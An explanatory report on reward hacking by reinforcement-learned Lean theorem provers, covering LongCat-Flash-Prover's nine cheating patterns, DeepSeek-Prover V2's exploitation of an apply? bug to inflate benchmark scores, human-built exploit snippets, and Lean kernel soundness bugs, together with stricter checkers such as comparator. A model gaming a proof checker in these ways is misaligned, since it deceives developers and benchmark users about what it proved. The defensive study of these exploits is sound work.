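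Bresolin and Mamino proved a general version for second-order arithmetic, whose statements can be about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. They showed that Lean proves such a statement exactly when the set theory with inaccessible cardinals does, and they checked one direction, from set theory to Lean, in Lean. Second-order arithmetic can describe most of the sets of real numbers that come up in everyday mathematics, but cannot express claims about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

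So a mathematician who accepts this set theory, and not just its consistency, should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Most mathematicians already accept ZFC, and few expect the inaccessible cardinals to cause problems, so the step from "derivable" to "true" is probably the safest in the chain.

### True statements that earn nothing

Some true statements have no proof for the kernel to accept. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system like Lean's has true statements about numbers that it can't prove. For example, the claim that Lean's own logic is consistent can be written in Lean as a statement about natural numbers, but if it is true, Lean has no valid proof of it. AlphaProof also tries to disprove each statement, but that would not help here, because a sound system can't disprove a true statement. Lean also can't settle the continuum hypothesis, which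 says that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

Other statements have proofs that a limited search will miss. Kang and Kim consider any program that proposes proofs, checks them and eventually gives up if none passes. The program may be a trained model, and it may make more attempts on some statements than on others. Kang and Kim prove that any such program must give up on infinitely many theorems. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add a list of those to the program, and it would then correctly sort every statement into provable and unprovable. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

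For the same reason, developers can't calculate in general how long a proof they need to allow for. If they could calculate an upper limit on the length of each provable statement's shortest proof, they could determine whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Some fairly short statements must therefore have only enormously long proofs. A better model finds more proofs within a given budget, but a long run of failures doesn't show that no proof exists.

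In training, these zeros mostly waste effort. They are more misleading when developers use them to judge the statements. Developers who drop every statement their model never proves lose the hardest theorems along with the false statements, because both get zero reward.

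## How have provers earned the reward without proving the theorem?

Even with a working kernel, the reward can be wrong if the kernel receives the wrong theorem or the reward pipeline misreads its result. Software outside the kernel handles both steps. Before the check, one part of Lean translates the model's text into a formal statement and a proof term, looking up the meaning of each symbol. After the check, Lean prints messages, and the developers' own script converts them into a reward of 1 or 0. At least two companies have trained provers that earned rewards through gaps in this software, without any fault in the kernel.

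### A sudden jump in the pass rate

Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the pass rate on the training problems used by Meituan's LongCat team rose sharply. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* traces the jump to the reward, which at that point required only that the model's file compile and that the target theorem in it match the assigned one. The model could write anything around the theorem.

The team had a good reason to allow this, because long proofs often need helper lemmas, extra definitions and library imports. But a theorem's meaning depends on the text before it, and some commands affect whether Lean checks the theorem at all.

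The team wrote a parser that breaks the assigned problem and the submitted file into their grammatical parts and looks for signs of cheating. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80, and this time the surge did not return. They then compared two models, one trained with the old reward up to step 100 and one trained with the repaired reward up to step 96. Each model wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems, and the team applied the checks one after another:

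| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The parser rejected 713 (71%) of the hacking model's 999 files that the old reward would have accepted. Only four of the files that compiled failed the test of the target theorem, so nearly all the cheating happened outside the theorem's own text. The speed of the surge is unsurprising because group-relative training reinforces an exploit most strongly on hard problems, and one trick can work on many of them.

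The hacking model also produced fewer apparently honest proofs, 286 compared with 499. It may have cheated on some theorems it could have proved, so 286 may understate its ability. There is no matching count from step 80, so it is unclear whether the hacking model lost skill after that point or the other model gained it.

The repaired model still wrote 203 files that passed the first two checks and failed the third, 29% of the 702. This may be because training resumed from a model that had probably begun to cheat already, and lasted only 16 more steps. Group-relative training can also be slow to remove cheating, because the model now learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt cheats.

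The parser may also be rejecting some honest proofs. Local notation and helper definitions have ordinary uses, and a strict rule against them would reject those too. The LongCat team did not break down the 203 files, so the two explanations are hard to separate. More training should reduce leftover cheating, but false alarms would continue for as long as the rule stayed in place. The 499 may include some cheating, because a file with a trick that the parser doesn't recognize would count as honest.

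### Nine patterns of cheating

The LongCat team found nine patterns in the hacking model's proofs and illustrated them with its own fake proofs of problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition. In that problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers such that whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S. The question is whether S must contain every positive integer, and the Lean theorem states that it must.

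In the crudest pattern, the prover changes the statement. The file contains a theorem with the right name that states only "True if and only if True", which Lean accepts at once.

In two patterns, the prover adds an assumption. It can declare an axiom that `False` holds, and since anything follows from a falsehood, one more line proves the target. It can also use Lean's `variable` command, which lets later theorems depend on a premise not written in them. If that premise is contradictory, the target again follows immediately.

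Three patterns redefine a concept that the problem uses. One of the team's fake proofs contains this line:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

One fake proof makes "a divides b" true for every pair of natural numbers. S has at least one member n, and every positive number now "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so every positive number is in S. Another fake proof redefines the power function so that it always returns 0. The difference is then 0 − 0, and every number divides 0. A third would work if the problem had named the number 2025 `year`. Redefining `year` as 15 would make the difference 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, which is also 0.

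The last three patterns skip some or all of the checking. The command `#exit` makes Lean ignore the rest of the file, so Lean never compiles a theorem placed below it, but a program that searches the text can still find it. The keyword `unsafe` turns off the rule against circular definitions. In the team's example, the main result and a helper rely on each other. Finally, Lean lets users write macros and other commands that change how it processes a file, and a model can use these to avoid the normal translation or hide error messages. This pattern overlaps with redefinition, since new notation can also change what a statement means.

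The paper does not report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear whether the model relied mainly on one trick or used many.

### When 1 + 0 = 0

Jason Rute, an AI researcher who works on theorem proving, has a smaller example of a redefined concept. He turns addition into multiplication and then "proves" that 1 + 0 = 0. One way to write this in Lean is:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

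theorem bad : (1 : Nat) + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

It works as follows:

1. The symbol `+` has no single fixed meaning in Lean. When it appears between two natural numbers, Lean looks up the operation that the file or library has registered as addition for that type.
2. The first line registers multiplication as the addition of natural numbers. Lean prefers the newest registration, so this one overrides the library's.
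3. Lean therefore translates the theorem as a claim that 1 × 0 = 0.
4. Since 1 × 0 evaluates to 0, the kernel accepts the proof `rfl`.

The kernel correctly accepted a valid proof of a true statement, with no added axioms. A program that compares the theorem's text with the assigned text would find no difference. But the first step in the four-link chain has failed, because the pipeline accepts a proof of 1 + 0 = 0, which does not follow from the axioms when `+` has its usual meaning.

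David Xu posted a similar demonstration in a discussion of DeepSeek-Prover V2 on Zulip, the chat site where many Lean users meet. Xu set Lean to interpret the name `Real.sqrt` as the function that returns its input unchanged, then proved that the square root of 2 is 2. SafeVerify, a checking tool that another participant had written, detected the trick by comparing the statements after translation.

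### DeepSeek's record and the `apply?` tactic

The Zulip discussion had started on 30 April 2025 with praise for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover, which had solved 49 PutnamBench problems. Ren and colleagues had also reported, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", that a 7-billion-parameter version unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one could not, which raised the total to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into a natural number. Ren and colleagues took this to be a technique for problems about finite sizes.

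The next day Wang Jingting noticed that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance without it. This tactic helps human users by searching the library for results that might help with the current goal. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` lists its suggestions and closes the goal with `sorry` so that the user can carry on with the rest of the file. Normally Lean then warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

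In Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear. Thomas Zhu reduced the problem to three lines that appear to prove `False`:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Two things go wrong together:

1. `apply?` finds no proof of `False` and fills the gap with a special kind of `sorry`, which Lean otherwise uses after it has reported an error.
2. `Type*` refers to a universe without settling which one. This causes a second error when Lean tries to finish the theorem.
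3. Because of the special `sorry`, Lean behaves as if the user had already seen an error message, and it suppresses further errors and warnings. But `apply?` had not reported any error.
4. Lean drops the theorem without telling the user. The name `f` does not exist afterwards, and the kernel has not approved anything.

In the small model's proofs, `Cardinal.toNat` played the part of `Type*`. The supposed technique for finite sizes was one half of an exploit.

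Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's provers, explained that the previous version's checking script relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 probably used the same method. Such a script accepts any file that produces no bad messages as a correct proof. The fault affected versions of Lean up to 4.12.0. DeepSeek had kept the test environment of its previous prover, so its model could still use a fault that Lean's developers had already removed.

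### How the Lean community found the fault

Auguste Poiroux rechecked all the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems, because his check relied on the same missing messages. Pietro Monticone then spotted an incomplete proof in the validation half of the set. A text search of the released solutions found `apply?` only in that one.

Zhu also ran into an unrelated bug in a newer version, Lean 4.19.0. The command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, could report none for a theorem that used `sorry`. For a while, this bug gave the false impression that the prover had got past this check too. DeepSeek had used the older version, where the command gave an error saying that the theorem did not exist, and there was no sign that DeepSeek's script ran the command.

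Participants disagreed about how to describe what had happened. Rute first presented it as an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that the kernel was sound, and that the main fault was a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute later agreed that he had been too sensational. Zhu at first thought the small model had hit the fault by coincidence, but changed his mind after seeing that `Cardinal.toNat` triggered it and had no other reason to be in the proofs.

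These views are compatible. Massot was right about where the fault lay, and a model can learn to exploit such a fault without understanding Lean's error messages. It only has to try the combination once and get a reward.

Zhu also suggested that `apply?` should simply fail when it finds no proof. Massot replied that Lean should not be made less pleasant for people to suit AI agents. Closing an unfinished goal with a warning is convenient for a human user, who knows that the proof is incomplete, but a training script can detect this only from Lean's messages.

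### Which scores changed

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, one on miniF2F and two by the small model on PutnamBench. People feared at the time that there were many more. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who warned that the discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense".

This fear turned out to be wrong for the main result. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on all 49 submitted proofs, and all passed. The score still fell to 47 out of 657 because two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much too easy. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes a later competitor, also gives DeepSeek's record as 47.

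In a revised paper in the summer of 2025, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, so the total of 62 no longer stands. On the validation half of miniF2F, the score in one group of algebra problems fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. The headline result, 88.9% on the test half, did not depend on the exploit. When SafeVerify's author ran it on the released proofs, the only false one was in the validation half.

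The missing algebra proof probably came from the training loop, though one participant took it as a sign that the large model had used the exploit too, because the original paper listed it among that model's results. Ren and colleagues had collected 220 of the 222 validation solutions during training, when a smaller prover was filling in DeepSeek-V3's sketches. They used the large model only on the remaining problems, and the two it solved were from a different group. Expert iteration may well have passed the false proof on to later models.

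### The same exploit in a tree search

The small model still used the exploit more than a year later, in experiments by other researchers. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a search method without training any models. In this method, a model proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language and then writes complete Lean proofs based on them. The search gives more attempts to branches whose proofs pass or whose steps a critic model rates highly.

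Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which records that these theorems depend on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The proofs got through anyway, because the standard check looked for the word `sorry` and the proofs contained `apply?` instead. Vamshi and Yang discovered this by running `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled. On 659 PutnamBench problems, the small DeepSeek model's results changed as follows:

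| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

The audit removed more proofs from the tree search than from ordinary sampling, but Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search, and the proportions support them. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the successes from ordinary sampling and 43% of those from the search, so the search seems to have found more of both real and false proofs, in about the same ratio. These figures come from single runs with small counts. A false pass could also influence the search, because it raised the score of its branch while the search was still running.

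Vamshi and Yang conclude that evaluations need what they call kernel-level auditing, which here means using Lean to check what each finished theorem depends on instead of relying on the compiler's messages and a text search. This works clearly better against the `apply?` exploit. But it would not catch Rute's redefined addition, which needs no extra axiom, and Vamshi and Yang note that their audit does not check what a theorem means.

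### Learned exploits and built demonstrations

The LongCat run is the best evidence that training itself can teach a prover to cheat. The surge came during training, and it did not recur when the team resumed from the same step with a different reward. A habit copied from human-written Lean code would not explain that difference.

The evidence is less direct for DeepSeek, because the company did not publish a training curve that shows the exploit spreading. Xin said he had not seen `apply?` in the previous prover's proofs, which suggests that the exploit was new in V2. Vamshi and Yang tested two other provers of similar size on the same problems in the same version of Lean, and none of those provers' successful proofs depended on `sorryAx`. The false proof among the solutions collected during training is also consistent with V2 having learned the exploit. Together, this evidence makes learning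 much more likely than chance, although the three provers differ in many other ways.

Rute raised a good objection to the idea that the model had learned an exploit, asking why it used `apply?` so rarely if `apply?` could close any goal. One reason is that the exploit needed a second element besides `apply?`, which alone still produced a warning in simple cases. Leni Aniva suggested another, that training had ended before the habit could take over. Almost all of the LongCat model's files passed the old checks, which shows how far such a habit can spread.

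People, not models, built the other examples, including Rute's redefined addition, Xu's square root, Zhu's three-line proof of `False` and the LongCat team's code for the Putnam problem. These show that an exploit is possible, but not that a model will find it in training. LongCat's model did use the nine patterns, but people wrote the published examples of them.

One participant in Rute's discussion expected every prover trained by reinforcement learning to use any exploit it comes across, since the reward counts the result as a correct proof. It is harder to judge how likely a model is to come across a given exploit. Xu pointed out that Lean code can run operating-system commands, so a model could tamper with the program that checks its proofs. Zhu thought this very unlikely because nothing in the training data would suggest it. Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model had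 certainly seen Lean code that runs such commands, and might start by using one for an innocent calculation. Nobody in the discussion reported a prover that had done this.

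## How should a proof from an untrusted model be checked?

The LongCat and DeepSeek pipelines relied on little more than a successful compile. Lean's reference manual recommends much more checking for a proof from someone the user doesn't trust. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. It then describes four increasingly strict checks.

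### From a clean compile to a trusted statement

The least strict check is that the file compiles without errors or warnings. An editor gives the same assurance by showing two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. This check catches unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics. But it does not cover the lemmas and axioms the theorem depends on, so the marks also appear when an imported lemma contains `sorry` or when the file declares an axiom that `False` holds.

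The command `#print axioms` closes this gap by listing every axiom that the theorem and its lemmas depend on. The list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Vamshi and Yang used this check in their audit.

However, a theorem that bypassed the kernel may not depend on any axiom. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) gave a short Lean program that writes a theorem called `falso` directly into Lean's record of accepted theorems. The theorem states `False`, and its "proof" is the proposition `False` itself, which proves nothing. Lean treats everything in the record as already checked by the kernel, so other theorems could use `falso`, and `#print axioms` reported no axioms for them.

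The remedy is to replay the proof with `lean4checker`, which reads the compiled files and sends every theorem and definition in them through the kernel again. Scott Morrison wrote a prototype within a day of Limperg's post, and it rejected `falso` because the proof had the wrong type.

Replay doesn't check whether the theorem is the one someone asked for. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) points out that his proof using a redefined addition passes the compile, the axiom list and `lean4checker`. Even when a user prints the theorem, Lean shows 1 + 0 = 0. `lean4checker` alone would also have missed DeepSeek's false proofs, because Lean had dropped those theorems from the compiled file and the kernel had nothing to reject.

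Both problems require the manual's strictest check, a comparison with a trusted statement using a tool called comparator. The manual recommends this check whenever a proof may be malicious, and lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk uses.

### How comparator works

Henrik Böving developed comparator at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organization that develops Lean. Someone the user trusts writes a *challenge* file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The model writes a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page (Reservoir is Lean's package index), the tool then works as follows:

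1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer. This is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles.
2. Another sandboxed program exports the compiled files to a simpler format. Comparator avoids loading compiled files itself, because they contain memory addresses that the program reading them follows blindly. A corrupted file could take over that program.
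3. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files. It also compares every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally the three standard ones.
5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel, including the imported library.

The current version can also send the export to several independently written kernels, and the manual says to use this option for any proof that may be malicious.

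Suppose the challenge is to prove 1 + 0 = 0, and a model submits a proof that uses Rute's redefinition of `+` as multiplication. The statements in the challenge and the solution look identical, but comparator compares them after Lean has translated them. `+` then refers to the library's addition in one and to multiplication in the other, so comparator rejects the proof. It needs no special rule for this trick, because any command that changes the statement's meaning also changes its translation.

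Comparator requires the two translations to match exactly, not just in meaning, so it could occasionally reject an honest proof, for example if different imports lead Lean to the same operation by a different route. Wrongly rejecting a proof is safer than wrongly accepting one, because it doesn't teach the model to cheat.

An exact match is not enough when a problem asks the solver to find an answer as well as prove it, because the challenge leaves a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Reservoir's page gives the example of a challenge to find a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is either "true" or "false". A model can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, because every proposition is equivalent to itself. According to the page, someone or something else must therefore always check such answers.

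Lean's own benchmark, Reservoir's *lean-eval*, uses comparator to check proofs. Solvers write their proofs in a separate folder and should not edit the challenge or the settings.

### Two lighter alternatives

SafeVerify, which caught David Xu's false square root, is an earlier tool by a Lean user known as GasStationManager. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, it also compares a submission with a trusted file, replays it through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. It differs from comparator mainly in having fewer safeguards. It has no sandbox, so users need their own if they fear that a file will tamper with the computer as it compiles. It also loads the compiled files directly and replays only the submitted file, not its imports.

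Mario Carneiro noticed that a cheat could therefore hide false theorems in an imported file. GasStationManager replied that his website accepts only single files, which can import only the libraries already installed there. A training pipeline that accepts one file per proof could rely on the same restriction.

The parser in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* works differently, on the text of the file before Lean translates it. It does not replay the proof, and it needs a rule for every trick. Comparator accepts local notation and helper definitions as long as they leave the target statement unchanged. Running Comparator on the repaired model's 203 files that the parser rejected would have helped to separate real cheating from false alarms.

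### Trusting the compiler

The tactic `decide` can prove a statement such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by evaluating it, but this is slow for large calculations. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

A proof that uses `native_decide` is only as reliable as the compiler and the compiled code. Many Lean functions have two versions: a logical definition, which the kernel uses, and a faster program that a library author has declared equivalent. Niels Voss, a participant in Rute's discussion of a better checker, said that Lean has hundreds of these replacements and thought it very unlikely that all were correct. If the two versions of a function disagree, `native_decide` can prove one result and ordinary evaluation can prove the opposite, and together these results prove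 `False`.

Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, collected ways to do this. One uses the counter in which Lean records how much work it has done. The exploit defines a function that takes a number, ignores it and returns the counter:

1. In Lean's logic, a function that ignores its input must return the same value for 0 and 1.
2. The compiled program reads the counter twice. The counter has moved on in between, so the two values differ.
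3. `native_decide` therefore proves that the values differ, and Lean's ordinary simplification tactic proves that they are equal.

Rute found this example especially interesting because it fits inside a single proof and uses only ordinary tactics. A model could use it without writing anything before the theorem, where a parser might look for cheating. Cameron Zwarich, who was working on a fix, wanted to start with the bugs that models in reinforcement learning were likely to hit, and deal later with those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

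In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which described another mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. The function cuts a piece out of a string of text. If someone asks for one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used the string "a truly marvelous proof", so Lean could prove that this phrase was equal to an empty string. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's last theorem.

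The file got the blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1, but it failed the axiom check because `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, from `native_decide`. Comparator would also reject the file if the permitted list contained only the three standard axioms. Replay alone would probably not have exposed the problem, because the file declares the result of the calculation as an axiom, and a kernel doesn't check whether axioms are true. Trail of Bits made clear that the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the bug about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

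Through version 4.28, Lean recorded every use of compiled code under one general axiom. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see exactly what the proof assumes.

The simplest defence in training is to forbid these axioms, though this rejects some honest work. One of the LongCat team's examples, a sketch for a 1969 Putnam problem, uses `native_decide` to show, correctly, that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. SafeVerify would reject any proof that kept that line. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* page, which documents the company's own checker, advises against permitting every axiom whose name fits the pattern that `native_decide` produces, because untrusted code could give a false axiom a matching name.

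### What strict checking costs in training

Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker nanoda, objected to Rute's proposal for a stricter official tool. He argued that replaying everything makes sense for a high-profile result but takes too much time and computing power for a training loop. GasStationManager replied that the checker defines the reward, so a model that explores enough will probably find any flaw in it. The model then learns the exploit instead of a correct proof.

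The LongCat run has shown how bad the damage from an exploit can get. In May 2025, before this was known, Bailey was reasonably unsure whether DeepSeek's model had used its exploit often enough to do much damage.

The best available measurement of checking time comes from the discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). Böving ran comparator on a recent proof of an Erdős problem, and it took 20 seconds on one processor core, including a recheck of all of Mathlib. He guessed that training would need each check to take a second or less. Jannis Limperg explained that speed matters because the expensive graphics chips that run the model sit idle while Lean checks a batch of proofs.

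Rute pointed out that only proofs that compile need the strict check. If a quarter of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's training steps compiled and each took 20 seconds to check, comparator would take about 11 hours on one core, or 40 seconds on 1,024 cores. That is a real expense, but a large company could afford it.

Most of the repeated work is also avoidable. Böving described a shortcut in which the checker treats theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as permitted axioms and skips their proofs. He refused to build this into comparator, because people would no longer know what it meant for a proof to pass the official tool. Limperg thought clear documentation would solve that problem. Rute agreed that the official tool should put certainty first, but warned that without a fast alternative, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's weaknesses.

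Axiom Math's checker, one of the faster tools, compares the statement and checks the axioms, but relies on Lean behaving correctly while Lean runs the model's code. Its documentation shows a response in 160 milliseconds, but for a trivial theorem, so the figure isn't comparable with Böving's 20 seconds. The documentation also warns that a creative adversary can get invalid proofs accepted, and recommends slower tools for untrusted code. This is a problem if the fast tool supplies a reward.

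Rute suggested in the earlier discussion using a fast checker for everyday work and a strict one every night or every week and on final results. If the two disagree, the developers have found either a bug or an exploit. In training, the model could still practise an exploit between strict checks, but the developers could go back to an earlier copy, as the LongCat team did at step 80. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the strict check runs often enough to catch an exploit before it spreads.

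### What comparator takes on trust

Comparator assumes that the challenge file is correct. Rute expected many challenge files to contain mistakes, and many proofs come without a challenge file. Böving called it an easy trap to extract the challenge automatically from the model's own file, because the untrusted model would then supply the challenge that its own proof is checked against.

A safer method is for a person to write the statement independently and use the model's theorem to prove it. Martin Dvořák sketched this for Fermat's last theorem in the discussion that Limperg started in 2023. He defined his own natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers in a few lines, restated the theorem with them, and derived his statement from the untrusted version. A reader then has to check only the new definitions and statement.

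The user also has to run the tool properly. If someone compiles the solution outside the sandbox first, its code could rewrite the challenge to state an easier theorem. The sandbox also has to work, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. Reservoir's page includes a command to guard against a known weakness in the sandbox.

Finally, the user trusts comparator's own code, Lean's logic and the kernels. Using several kernels helps only if they don't all share the same bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several kernel bugs fixed in that release. Some of them could have led comparator to accept a false proof if the user had not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

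## Can the kernel itself accept a false theorem?

Yes, and in 2026 people working with AI models got Lean's kernel to accept false theorems several times. A kernel is an ordinary program, so its authors can leave out a check or get one wrong. The mistake is hard to catch because replaying a proof only runs the same kernel again.

Rocq, formerly named Coq, is an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues report that its users have found about one critical bug a year on average. They trust the logic and attribute the bugs to its implementation, because an efficient type checker is complicated and relies on unwritten assumptions that later changes can easily break.

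In March 2026, a researcher using Anthropic's Claude found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The search missed at least one bug in Lean's kernel, which became known that July. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to it.

### Two attacks that comparator stopped

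In January, Hanson (2026) posted the first exploit of the year in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. It was a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem that passed both SafeVerify and `lean4checker`. To save time, Lean's kernel calculates directly with numbers in the computer's memory. Hanson's file ran a small program that gave the kernel a damaged number, which safe Lean code cannot produce. The kernel then produced contradictory results when it compared this number with another, and Hanson used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem.

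Comparator rejected the file. It writes the solution out as text and reads it back in, which turned the damaged number into an ordinary one, and the contradiction disappeared. Henrik Böving replied that he had designed comparator to prevent this kind of attack. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user, and thought its weaknesses against a hostile user were probably very hard or impossible to fix.

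SafeVerify's author fixed the tool within six hours. The exploit relied on a definition marked `unsafe`, which SafeVerify was meant to reject. But SafeVerify checked for these definitions only after the replay, which had left them out.

Patrick Hulin found the next bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. A finished definition must not mention a variable that it doesn't introduce. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) play down the danger because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was again unaffected.

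### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published his "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's Lean file contained no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` listed no axioms. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), comparator gave no protection on its own this time, because the bug also worked on exported proofs.

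The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Here is a harmless example of such a type:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, which may be empty. It is nested because the definition of `Tree` puts `Tree` inside another inductive type, `List`. The kernel handles it as follows:

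1. It makes a temporary copy of the list type in which every entry is a `Tree`.
2. It replaces `List Tree` with this copy, so that it has two ordinary types that refer to each other.
3. It checks these two types and works out their rules for induction.

The copy keeps only what the contents of the original type mention. Some types also take an argument that their contents never mention. The kernel dropped such arguments when it made the copy, so it never checked them. It could therefore accept an expression that broke the typing rules, and Kumar's file used one to derive a contradiction.

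Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered this, because the part of Lean that translates the user's text also checks the argument. Kumar's file used a *metaprogram*, a program that builds definitions and can send them straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejected this because the kernel is supposed to be safe whatever the rest of Lean sends it, and because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly.

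The proof also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, which checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped but had an unrelated bug. Some expressions take one component out of a structure, as `h.left` takes the first half of a proof of "p and q". Internally, such an expression contains the name of the type of structure it applies to, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. The "disproof" had an expression with a wrong name inside the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted it.

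Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug. Nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

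On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Within days the security researcher Jonathan Brossard built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1, and Lean's replay tool accepted it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10, and VulnCheck later rated it 6.8. Brossard also quoted de Moura's prediction that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs.

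### The August bug hunt

People found more bugs over the next few weeks, mainly because they were now looking for them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several by searching the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. Lean's developers fixed these in version 4.33.0, which also included the Collatz fix. The release notes (2026) list two soundness bugs that could have let a false proof past comparator if the user relied on Lean's kernel alone. One was the Collatz bug, and the other was a failure to recognize some complicated descriptions of `Prop`, the type of all propositions.

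Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work.

One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never reports unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it would also accept that a equals c, even if it had earlier rejected this. Each acceptance was correct, but the result of a test now depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A crafted definition used this to obtain an induction rule whose parts did not match, and an OpenAI agent used the mismatch to construct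 two different proofs of `False`. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which now guards against the bug, records that version 4.28.0 already had it and that affected kernels rebuilt the same faulty rule when they rechecked an exported proof.

The next bug was in the kernel's test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, which makes it dangerous to take information out of a proof. For example, a proof of "there is a natural number" can use 0 or 1 as the number, so if a later step could recover the number, it would follow that 0 = 1. The kernel has a guard against this, but the guard works only if the test identifies the proposition as one. In some cases where the test could not reach a result, it returned "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the expression, and the guard did not apply. The first fix was incomplete because another file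 in the kernel contained its own copy of the faulty test. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) include a second fix, for the copy.

The last bug was in Lean's memory management, not in the kernel's logic. A running Lean program counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker could push it past its maximum on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory. Lean might then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could exploit this to construct a proof of `False`.

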